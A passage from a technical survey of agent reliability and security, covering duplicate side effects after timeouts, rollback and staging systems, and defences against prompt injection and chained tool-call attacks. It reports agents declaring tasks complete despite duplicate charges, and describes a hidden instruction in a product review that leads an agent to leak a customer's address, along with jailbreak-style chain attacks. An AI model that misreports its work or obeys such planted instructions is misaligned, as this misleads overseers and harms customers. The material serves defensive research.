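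I wouldn't conclude from this that shops should remove `get_order`. The operator in LIMBO knows the truth and is usually available, and only one of the social platforms lacks a read-back path, so the 13 percent comes from a single kind of write. Up-to-date reads also worked well after a lost acknowledgement, which is the fault they can resolve. Agents that checked before repeating the write then created duplicates in 0.8 percent of episodes, compared with 13.4 percent when reads lagged.

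The guard had a similar drawback. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the guard would check before any identical retry, it asked the operator about late commits in 3 percent of episodes instead of 12. Its late-commit duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent, because the guard couldn't detect requests still in transit either. The guard did help MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models, whose exactly-once success rose from 59 to 76 percent with the original contract.

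Automatic retries did the most harm. Many client libraries repeat a request after a timeout without notifying the calling program. When Li imitated this behavior, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent because the software repeated the write before the model could check.

### False reports of success

Agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that contained a duplicate. In 80 percent, they also listed nothing as uncertain. A person reading these reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

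The agent could not have avoided some of these mistaken reports, because it can't detect a redelivered request if every reply indicates success. But after a late commit, the agent had received a timeout and repeated the write itself, so it could at least have listed the write as uncertain.

Agents weren't more careful with actions that couldn't be undone. When a fault left it unclear whether an action had gone through, they repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6 percent of episodes and reversible writes in 6.3 percent, though the difference could be due to chance.

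### How far LIMBO's numbers apply

LIMBO can't show how often agents create duplicates in ordinary use, because Li injected a fault into nearly every episode. Estimating that rate would require data on how often real services lose replies or delay requests, and how long the delays last.

Thousands of episodes also contain less information than their number suggests, because episodes from the same template tend to turn out alike. Li accounts for this with wide margins of error. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 25 percent on late commits has a 95 percent interval from 13 to 42 percent. The differences between keys and no keys are large enough to be clear despite such margins, but the ranking of the frontier models may not be reliable.

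Every task ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed this sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a read-back can resolve and from 58 to 71 percent on late commits. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models. An ordinary customer request wouldn't include such a sentence, so a shop would have to add it to the agent's instructions.

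Li alone designed the services, tasks, faults and grading, and accessed all the models through one gateway with default settings. The services follow documented conventions, such as those of the payment company Stripe, but another researcher might have chosen a different mix of contracts and found different shares for model and contract. Li has promised to release the code and data when the paper is published.

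### Other tests of checking before a retry

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) introduced the paired design that LIMBO uses, in which the agent sees the same timeout in two episodes but the write completed in only one of them. According to Li, the five models in Sun's tests retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The frontier models Li tested did far better after lost acknowledgements. The difference may be due to newer models or to the instruction to act exactly once.

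*AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses similar pairs for tasks such as submitting a refund or booking a train. The first call returns a status like "pending", and a legitimate query always returns the true state, so an agent that checks first can succeed in both versions. This tests whether agents check, but not what they do when a check finds nothing while the request is still in transit. *FinalityBench* (2026) comes closer to that problem by pairing payments that look identical when the agent has to decide, although one will settle and the other will fail. It notes that waiting may be the best first move in both cases.

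In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested a wrapper that attaches a key to each call and checks the outside state before allowing a retry. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two simulated tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 percent when the agent activated a customer account, and from 76 to 20 percent when it recorded an invoice.

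This comparison favors the wrapper, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li built a similar wrapper for LIMBO, without the keys, and compared it with agents that could choose to check for themselves. This wrapper changed exactly-once success by at most three points for any of the four models. Mansoor and colleagues also describe the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but two of the six results in their table fall just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.050 and 0.062).

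In a smaller test by Mansoor and colleagues, an agent that checked but never retried finished 80 percent of its tasks, with duplicates in 20 percent of runs. Surprisingly, the full wrapper finished only 72 percent, with duplicates in 28 percent. The researchers treat the two results as comparable and conclude that the check matters more than the retry. No version used keys without checks, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the keys.

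### Other tests of keys

IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy, reports results from scripted agents that follow fixed rules. The results showed that a key protects a write only if it stays the same across retries. Li reached the same conclusion after observing keys fail this way with real models.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a timeout, an empty read that might be out of date, the key of the original request and a full explanation of how keys work. With no other key in the prompt, all three reused the right one in 40 of 40 trials. They then added a line with a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in only 10 trials when the second was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". The other two versions, Sol and Terra, always used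 the right key.

A shop's agent could make this mistake if a log in its context contained the key for another customer's refund, which is one more reason not to let the model supply keys.

Liu and colleagues also scored each retry by whether the evidence justified it. With the "Candidate recovery key" line, Luna made 11 retries with the useless key. Each retry would have worked if the original request had failed, but would have created a duplicate if it had succeeded. A test of only the final result could therefore have counted a lucky guess as a safe recovery.

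A single decision may not predict what an agent does over a whole task. In one supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 trials. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 calls per task, the same model created duplicates in 65 percent of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Advice on what to do next

Zhu and colleagues used their recovery controller, described earlier, to test whether a planner's advice helps a model recover from failed tasks. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, received the same evidence about each failed task, with or without the planner's recommended next action. With the advice, the models completed 30 of 58 tasks in a way the controller could certify as safe from the available evidence, compared with 9 without it. The controller blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the advice and 317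 without it.

Advice from a much simpler program might have worked as well. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler policies, including one that mainly checks and waits, each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for a set of fixed rules. Both tests gave the controller the full description of possible outcomes and delays that it depends on.

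General advice helped less in a test with real software. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code, and checked the resulting files and issues. In the three main comparisons, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder. Gupta then revised the advice and tested it on six related tasks. Agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with the new advice and 142 with the neutral reminder. GPT-4o mini improved, while the newer Sol and Claude models already completed every recoverable case.

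## Tests of systems that stage or undo side effects

A task often contains several writes, and a later one can fail after the earlier ones have taken effect. Researchers have adapted two techniques from databases for this problem: undoing the earlier writes, and delaying them until the whole task may go ahead.

### Sagas and staging

A *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, splits a long job into short steps and pairs each step with a compensation that undoes it. Each step takes effect immediately. If one fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. *Staging* instead holds effects back and releases them only when the task is allowed to commit.

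Suppose the shop refunds a broken lamp only if a courier can collect it. The agent refunds Lena, emails her about the refund and the collection, and then tries to book a courier. The booking fails because no courier serves her address.

| Step | Saga | Staging | Can either method recall the effect later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `refund_order` | Pays 42 dollars, then charges Lena 42 dollars after the failure | Holds the refund, then drops it | Only through a new charge, which her bank may decline |
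| 2. `send_email` | Sends the email, and can only send a correction after the failure | Holds the email, then drops it | No |
| 3. `book_courier` | Fails, so there is nothing to undo | Runs at once because the shop could cancel a booking, and fails | Yes, by cancelling |

Staging works better here because the failure comes before the release. Once the email has gone out, staging can't recall it either.

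Staging also has drawbacks. While the refund waits, the agent has only a placeholder reply, so it can't use the refund number in a later step. A held call hasn't been tried, so if the shop had staged the courier booking too, it would have discovered the problem only on release, perhaps after paying the refund.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a saga system for agents whose steps nobody knows in advance. RAC intercepts each tool call and logs it with its result. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

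1. If the error looks temporary, it waits and repeats the call.
2. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, it reconstructs the order of the calls from the log and compensates for all of them, starting with the latest.
4. It adds a report to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

To undo `book_flight`, RAC needs the name of the cancelling tool and the booking reference to pass to it. A developer can name the cancelling tool in the agent's configuration or in the tool's MCP definition, using the new `x-compensation-tool` annotation. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to identify it, as it did in most of the experiments.

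If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this rule by pointing to printing, which has no opposite, and argue that raising an error for every such tool would disrupt normal work. But the rule also applies to `send_email`, so RAC could charge Lena's card again and treat the email about her refund as having no side effects.

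RAC doesn't use idempotency keys either, as Trofimov and Novikov note. If it misclassifies a lost reply as a temporary error, it may pay Lena twice.

The tests used τ²-bench and REALM-Bench, a set of planning tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the main model. The baselines were a plain agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, which plans a task and its compensations in advance. On five REALM-Bench tasks whose prompts listed the possible failures, nearly every run succeeded, but token use differed. One task took about 10,000 tokens with RAC and 250,000 with SagaLLM.

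Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the prompt didn't mention. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights, the last of which always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

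The flight task most resembles Lena's. The agent should cancel the first two bookings and stop. The results list 15 compensations for RAC, although one rollback needs only two, so agents apparently booked and cancelled flights repeatedly. With GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs of this task, while the plain agent solved the task with permanent failures every time. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems. The SagaLLM figures also come from a repaired version because its published code didn't run.

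On τ²-bench, an agent could also succeed by handing a case to a human. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97 percent of runs in each domain, while the plain agent succeeded in 45 to 90 percent. In the telecom domain, RAC completed 99 percent of tasks without a handover, compared with 2 percent for SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues suspect that RAC's recovery prompts caused this difference, in which case it is weak evidence about compensation.

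### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with staging. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, which assigns its calls to an effect class:

| Effect class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable booking | Runs it | Lets the effect stand | Compensates |
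| Bufferable | A write to a local file | Holds it | Runs it | Drops it |
| Irreversible | An email or a bank transfer | Holds it | Runs it | Drops it |

In Lena's case, Atomix would hold the refund and the email but try the courier booking at once.

Before it releases anything, Atomix also checks whether other agents are still working on the same data. It puts the calls that must succeed or fail together into a numbered *transaction*. Once the agent has made all these calls, the host *seals* the transaction, so no more calls can join it. Each resource r, such as an order, has a *frontier* F(r). The host raises F(r) to n only after every transaction numbered below n that touches r has finished. Transaction n may commit only if

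F(r) ≥ n for every resource r that it read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 cancels order W1047733 while transaction 8 prepares a refund and an email for it. Transaction 8 has to wait for transaction 7 to finish, and by then the order has changed. Atomix therefore drops the held refund and email and schedules a retry based on the current record.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 on τ-bench's shop tasks. The test software injected faults into individual calls at deliberately high rates. A call could fail before it ran, take effect and lose its reply, arrive twice or time out, and a compensation could fail too. The table gives the percentage of 30 tasks that each system finished without leftover or duplicate effects. In the last column, faults came three in a row and affected about 12 percent of calls:

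| System | 10% of calls | 30% of calls | In bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73 | 57 | 67 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63 | 53 | 57 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 40 | 3 | 60 |
| Saga | 37 | 7 | 43 |
| No protection | 27 | 0 | 60 |

Atomix's lead over checkpoints could be due to chance, and it was still not statistically significant in a larger comparison with 114 runs each. Its lead over an unprotected agent depends heavily on the pattern of faults: it was 46 points at the 10 percent rate but only 7 when faults came in bursts, because each task then had fewer separate failures. If failures of real services tend to cluster, the last column may better reflect Atomix's benefit in practice.

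A second experiment tested 500 emails from tasks that later had to abort. Atomix sent none of them, while 200 were sent with checkpoints, 400 with a saga and all 500 without protection. Every system delivered the 500 emails it was supposed to send. The saga failed because it is designed to send an email as soon as the agent asks. The reserve-and-confirm system also stopped every email from the aborted tasks, but its email tool needed about 50 lines of code, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

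Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the rival mechanisms themselves, so these results don't measure commercial products.

Atomix works only if the adapters are correct. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong effect class, it sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. When an adapter omitted some of the resources that a tool touches, 66 of 200 trials ended in conflicting changes. Listing too many resources is safer, because it only makes transactions wait unnecessarily.

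Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions. When the researchers added a separate check, it stopped all of them. The shop would need a similar check to catch an 84-dollar refund for one lamp. Atomix also releases irreversible effects one after another. If the email server fails permanently after the refund has gone out, Atomix can only report the incomplete result to an operator.

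### Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, use staging to check a task as a whole. Cordon works in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent changes files in a private copy, and outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message draws on.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks all the pending changes together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the policy.
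3. **Commit or abort.** Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards them all.

For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call looks routine, and the summary may not contain the key in its original form. But Cordon can block the message because its record connects the message to the log.

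If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon flags the command for manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. It resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The main test of Cordon injected risky actions instead of lost replies. In 45 workflows, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was led to change sensitive files, leak secrets or delete many files. Without a defence, the agent carried out the harmful action every time. Cordon stopped all 45 cases, while versions of nine existing kinds of defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26.

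Chen and colleagues adapted the rival defences and designed the workflows, which contained the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules cover. They also tested each rival defence on only five of the workflows, so the figure of 14 doesn't show how many cases several defences would catch together.

A separate test ran five scripted mistakes three times each. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and work could continue in all 15 trials. Resetting and cleaning the files with Git, a version-control program, succeeded in 12 of the 15. Cordon can therefore undo local changes, but it cannot reverse a refund that has already reached Lena's bank.

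The agent completed 90 percent of ordinary τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. In the risky workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a person approved every request, and 25.6 seconds with the plain agent. Cordon was faster when it rejected risky actions, mainly because it ended those tasks early.

Cordon needs a developer to declare what each tool reads, changes and sends, and when it needs approval. If a tool's effects can't be described, Cordon rejects the call or records a violation. RAC instead assumes that a tool with no known compensation is harmless.

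### Several agents working at once

Staging doesn't suit jobs such as repairing a live computer cluster, where an agent has to see the effect of one change before it can choose the next. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore let most writes take effect immediately, even when several agents share the same system.

CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one, which decides whether its plan still works and repairs only the affected part. If writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in the right order. Before making a change, each tool saves what it needs to undo it, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. CoAgent holds back emails and payments until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

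On ten pairs of conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as serial execution, and its results were correct about 5 percent less often. Conventional locking was barely faster than serial execution. Agents without coordination passed 13 percent of trials. CoAgent failed five of 100 trials, each time because an agent misjudged whether a notification it had received mattered.

### Restoring the agent but not the world

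Many agent programs save checkpoints so that a user can go back after a mistake or crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but does not reverse any payments the agent has made since then.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could exploit this. An agent sends Bob 500 dollars under a new reference number. Bob controls another service that the agent uses, and he makes it return a reply that crashes the agent. The program restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then pays again under a different reference number, so the bank's duplicate check finds no match. The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the Qwen3-32B model. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did.

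A restore can also bring back a used approval. In a second attack, an employee obtains permission to delete one customer's data, uses it, rewinds the agent and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature. Keeping a list of used approvals on the server prevented the attack.

ACRFence would log irreversible calls outside the agent and have a second language model compare them with any calls made after a restore. If a call had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the saved reply instead of running the call again. If the purpose differed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For example, a genuine refund for Lena's second lamp might look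 like a repeat of the first refund.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes REMIT, a mechanism of the same kind inside the agent's runtime. Mraz and colleagues suggest saving every model output and tool reply, so that after a crash the host can replay them up to the failure without asking the model to decide again. This wouldn't help a user who rewinds so the agent can try something different. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) argues that ACRFence, Atomix and Cordon each address only part of the security problem.

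### Who describes the tools

The systems that researchers have built all need facts about a tool that its schema doesn't contain:

| System | Facts it needs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | Which tool cancels the effect, and with what inputs | A language model looks for one, and if it finds none, RAC assumes no side effects |
| Atomix | Resources, effect class, idempotency key and compensation | Effects can escape, conflict or remain after an abort |
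| Cordon | What the tool reads, changes and sends, and when it needs approval | Cordon rejects the call or records a violation |
| CoAgent | What the tool reads and changes, and how to undo it | Agents can't use the tool |

Developers usually supply these facts by hand. The code is short, with 331 lines of declarations in total across Atomix's 20 adapters. But the developer has to know how somebody else's service behaves, such as whether a courier charges for a cancelled booking.

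Trofimov and Novikov point out that each existing system relies on its own declarations, not on a shared contract that others could reuse. A shop that changed from Atomix to Cordon would have to describe `refund_order` again. RAC's MCP annotation is a partial exception, because a tool's developer can write it once for every agent that supports it. But it names only the compensating tool, not any deadline or fee.

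Language models can write some tools and the steps to undo their effects. In CoAgent, a second agent that may inspect a system but not change it writes tools for the other agents. For a computer cluster, it wrote 25 tools, including 12 that make changes and can each be undone. Agents using these tools solved 63 of 71 tasks, compared with 45 for agents that wrote their own commands. Part of the gain came from the list of tools, which suggested where to look for faults. An agent can learn how to restore a cluster's settings by inspecting the cluster, but it can't learn the cost of cancelling a delivery from a courier's schema.

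### Redesigning services for agents

Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services provide the missing support themselves. Their five proposed features would each require something from the courier company in Lena's example:

| Proposed feature | Use in Lena's case | What the courier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a task identifier and revert everything done under it | Cancel all bookings for her return with one request | Record the identifier and pass it to subcontractors |
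| Make writes tentative until confirmed, or provide a compensation | Hold a collection slot until the refund is ready | Keep the slot free, or support cancellation |
| Make a write depend on what the agent read | Book only if the price hasn't changed | Check the price again when booking |
| Declare whether an operation is read-only, idempotent or reversible, and name its inverse | Find the right cancellation tool | Keep the descriptions accurate |
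| Offer cheap private copies of its data | Compare different collection schedules | Store the copies and resolve conflicts when merging them |

Accurate descriptions would probably be the cheapest change to start with. Tentative bookings cost more, because if agents hold six of a courier's ten slots while they work, which can take hours, the courier can sell only the other four. An automatic time limit would free the slots sooner, but it could also cancel bookings that an agent still needed. Mraz and colleagues don't settle how long services should hold tentative writes or estimate what the redesign would cost.

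The shop would get most of the benefit while the courier bore the burden, so the courier might offer only short holds or charge for them. The less burdensome features can't replace tentative bookings in every task, though, because irreversible effects at separate services can happen together only if the services cooperate, as in the two-phase commit described earlier.

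## Attacks built from individually permitted calls

So far, agents have broken rules through mistakes or faults. An attacker can also lead an agent to break them through a series of calls that are each permitted.

Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to email her a summary of the day's product reviews, which it reads with the `get_reviews` tool. One review contains a hidden instruction to look up Lena's order and email her address to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it calls `get_reviews`, `get_order` and `send_email`. The shop permits all three, and every call is schema-valid, but together they leak Lena's address. Hiding instructions in data that a model will read is called *prompt injection*.

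The shop could limit `send_email` to its own staff and customers, but the stranger may be a customer. Whether the email is acceptable depends on where its contents came from, which the call doesn't record. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes chains of individually harmless tools among 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The combination is dangerous because models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell who wrote them. The shop's agent has all three capabilities, and would still have them without `get_reviews` if it also reads customers' emails.

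Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text in the address. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a value, which is actually a password, from a local file into a public internet record.

The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog concludes that risk depends on the whole session, not on any one server. For example, whether a tool that searches emails is safe depends on the agent's other tools. Users often combine servers from several developers, so they can create all three conditions without anyone planning it. The annotations proposed in SEP-1913 could help a host notice the combination.

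Willison advises users to avoid combining the three conditions. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. But the three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker who wants money needs only a way to reach an agent that has a tool like `refund_order`.

### When the user is the attacker

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who instruct the agent directly. A language model devised 483 chains of two to six calls, in which every call except the last had to look harmless. In one chain, three routine requests to tidy up files destroy the only copy of an important document. Software first ran each chain to confirm it worked. The agent then received the early steps as a ready-made conversation history, and the attacker had up to three turns to obtain the final call.

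Eight models released in 2024 and 2025 completed the attack in 91.2 percent of cases on average. GPT-4.1 judged whether each attack had succeeded, although it had also devised the chains. Li and colleagues haven't yet compared its verdicts with human ones.

The chains explain only part of this figure, because these agents would often have done the harm without them. On 390 of the cases, attacks succeeded 95.1 percent of the time with the full chain and 72.8 percent of the time with a single request and no history. The attacker also knew all the tools and data in advance. On real MCP servers, where the attacker saw only the tool schemas, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 35.5 percent of cases with prepared chains and 12.5 percent without them.

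Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, chose harmful tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when it saw them stated openly. An evaluator compared the agent's calls with a prepared sequence to decide whether the attack had worked. The table gives success rates in percent for persuasion, where the attacker talks the agent into the whole task, and for chains of harmless-looking calls. The last two columns repeat the chain attack with a defence, either a safety reminder in the prompt or Llama Guard, a model that screens incoming requests:

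| Model | Persuasion | Chain | Chain, with reminder | Chain, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 61.2 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 46.7 |

Claude resisted persuasion far better than it resisted chains of tool calls. Part of the gap may be because the attacker had up to 20 turns for a chain but only 7 for persuasion.

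Li and colleagues tested five defences on GPT-4.1, each added to the prompt. The most effective on the first attempt had the agent weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call. It cut the attack success rate on that attempt from 87.4 to 58.6 percent, but the rate rose to 86.7 percent by the third. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks kept the rate lower, at 78.1 percent after three attempts. Showing the attacker the exact text of a defence lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, because the attacker began trying to argue around the defence, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

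### Newer models

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated shop with 33 tools. The attackers want something that the shop's policy expressly forbids, so checking each call on its own could often stop them. To score each run, a program looks for forbidden calls and compares the final database with the correct one, using a language model only to compare free text. An agent also fails if it resists the attack but doesn't complete a permitted alternative.

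One of their results does concern sequences. The failure rate rose by 17 percent on average when the attacker first had the agent complete an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. Two defences reduced failures by only 8 to 9 percent.

Other tests hide the attack in data. *ToolHazard* (2026) does this in tasks averaging about 16 steps and uses a program to check whether each attack worked. The results suggest that a model that resists attacks in one format may be vulnerable to another. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1.2 percent of the time in one format and 59.1 percent in another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates ranged from 3.5 to 63.2 percent.

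In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks of this kind against each of five models. Without any added defence, 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1 percent against the older GPT-4.1. They warn that these attacks were fixed in advance, and that in a large earlier test, attackers who adapted had some success against every frontier model tested. The newest models in Li's and Jiang's tests of chain attacks were ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the success rates they report may be too high for current models.

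### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow tracking* makes the source of data part of every check. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. The basic method has three steps:

1. **Label.** When data enters the system, software marks it as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
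2. **Combine.** When the model uses several pieces of data, its output is untrusted if any of them was. Only people who may read every piece may read the output. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).
3. **Check.** A call with consequences may run only if everything that led to it was trusted. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient may read that data.

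In the attack on Lena, the labels on the agent's context change as follows:

| Event | Trusted? | Who may read the context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a summary | Yes | Anyone | None needed |
| `get_reviews` | No | Anyone | Runs, because it only reads |
| `get_order` for Lena's order | No | Staff and Lena | Runs, because it only reads |
| `send_email` to the stranger | No | Staff and Lena | Blocked under both rules |

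The software blocks the email without having to recognize the hidden instruction. The rule about recipients would also stop a dishonest employee who asked for the address openly, because it applies no matter who makes the request. The rule wouldn't stop a user from having files deleted, because deleting them sends nothing outside the system.

### When labels block too much

After the agent reads the reviews, its whole context is untrusted, so the first rule also blocks the summary that the employee asked for. Costa and colleagues measured this problem on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

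| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding untrusted results from the model. It stores the reviews in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the reviews and write the summary into another variable. The first model then passes that variable to `send_email` as the body. The first model's context stays trusted, so the shop can permit an untrusted body as long as the choice of recipient is trusted. The hidden instruction could still distort the summary but couldn't change the recipient.

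Sometimes the first model's next step depends on the content of the data. In that case, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The shop may decide to trust such an answer because it leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

With GPT-4o, average completion across the four settings fell from 84 percent without checks to 42 percent with simple labels and 50 percent with FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over simple labels grew from 8 to 16 points, so better models may reduce the drop in completion. GPT-4o's 34-point drop with FIDES is still large.

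With the checks on, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successful attacks, compared with 152 against the plain agent. They had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the result confirms that the checks work when the labels are right. But a shop has to label its own data without knowing where the next attack will appear.

Narrower labels could also reduce the number of blocked calls. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which earlier messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from only those. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced particular sensitive arguments. Such methods block fewer calls, but they depend on correctly judging which inputs influenced a language model's output.

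### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further and has the model write its whole plan before anyone reads untrusted data. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the work between two models. A *privileged* model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A *quarantined* model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. For the employee's request, the program might be:

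```python
reviews = get_reviews(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these reviews.", reviews)
send_email(to="employee@example.com",
           subject="Today's reviews", body=summary)
```

The program contains no call to `get_order`, so the hidden instruction can't cause one. Untrusted data can determine which branch of a program runs, but it can't add a new branch. This is stricter than the programmatic tool calling described earlier, in which a model may read results and then write another program.

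A fixed plan doesn't protect the values passed through it. If the program replies to an email address found in a review, an attacker can supply the address. CaMeL therefore also records the source and permitted readers of each value, and a policy written in code checks them before every call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a control that only permits or forbids email would miss such a leak.

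Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that teams of agents carried out together. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off the policies on data, so these drops reflect only the separation of plans from data. Also restricting who can receive data would probably lower completion further.

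Some of this drawback comes from poor tool descriptions. The privileged model has to write code that handles a result it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of every result to the benchmark's tools. MCP's optional output schemas could supply this information.

A plan also can't include steps that nobody can foresee. If the employee asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's letter requests, the right calls depend on the letter. Costa and colleagues found this kind of dependence in 5 percent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks, and about 43 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. Fixed plans therefore suit routine jobs such as summaries much better than open-ended ones. The problem is hard to avoid for requests like the employee's, because an agent that obeys the supplier's instructions can also obey an attacker's.

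### Checking plans and teams of agents

*CaMeLoT*, whose check for unresolved incident tickets appeared earlier, can also check where the data in a CaMeL plan comes from. It gives each value one of four source labels, and a value derived from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. A rule can forbid an untrusted recipient or require confirmation before a risky call. If a plan fails the check, the privileged model also receives the path that broke the rule. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It leaves checks that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

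Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. For example, one agent might read the reviews and put a summary in its instructions to a second agent that sends emails. The second agent treats those instructions as trusted, so a hidden command in the summary can change its plan. The team as a whole then breaks CaMeL's rules even though each agent follows them. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent.

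The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects instructions that contain anything from a tool's result. No attack in the tests succeeded against it. On the professional tasks, it lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

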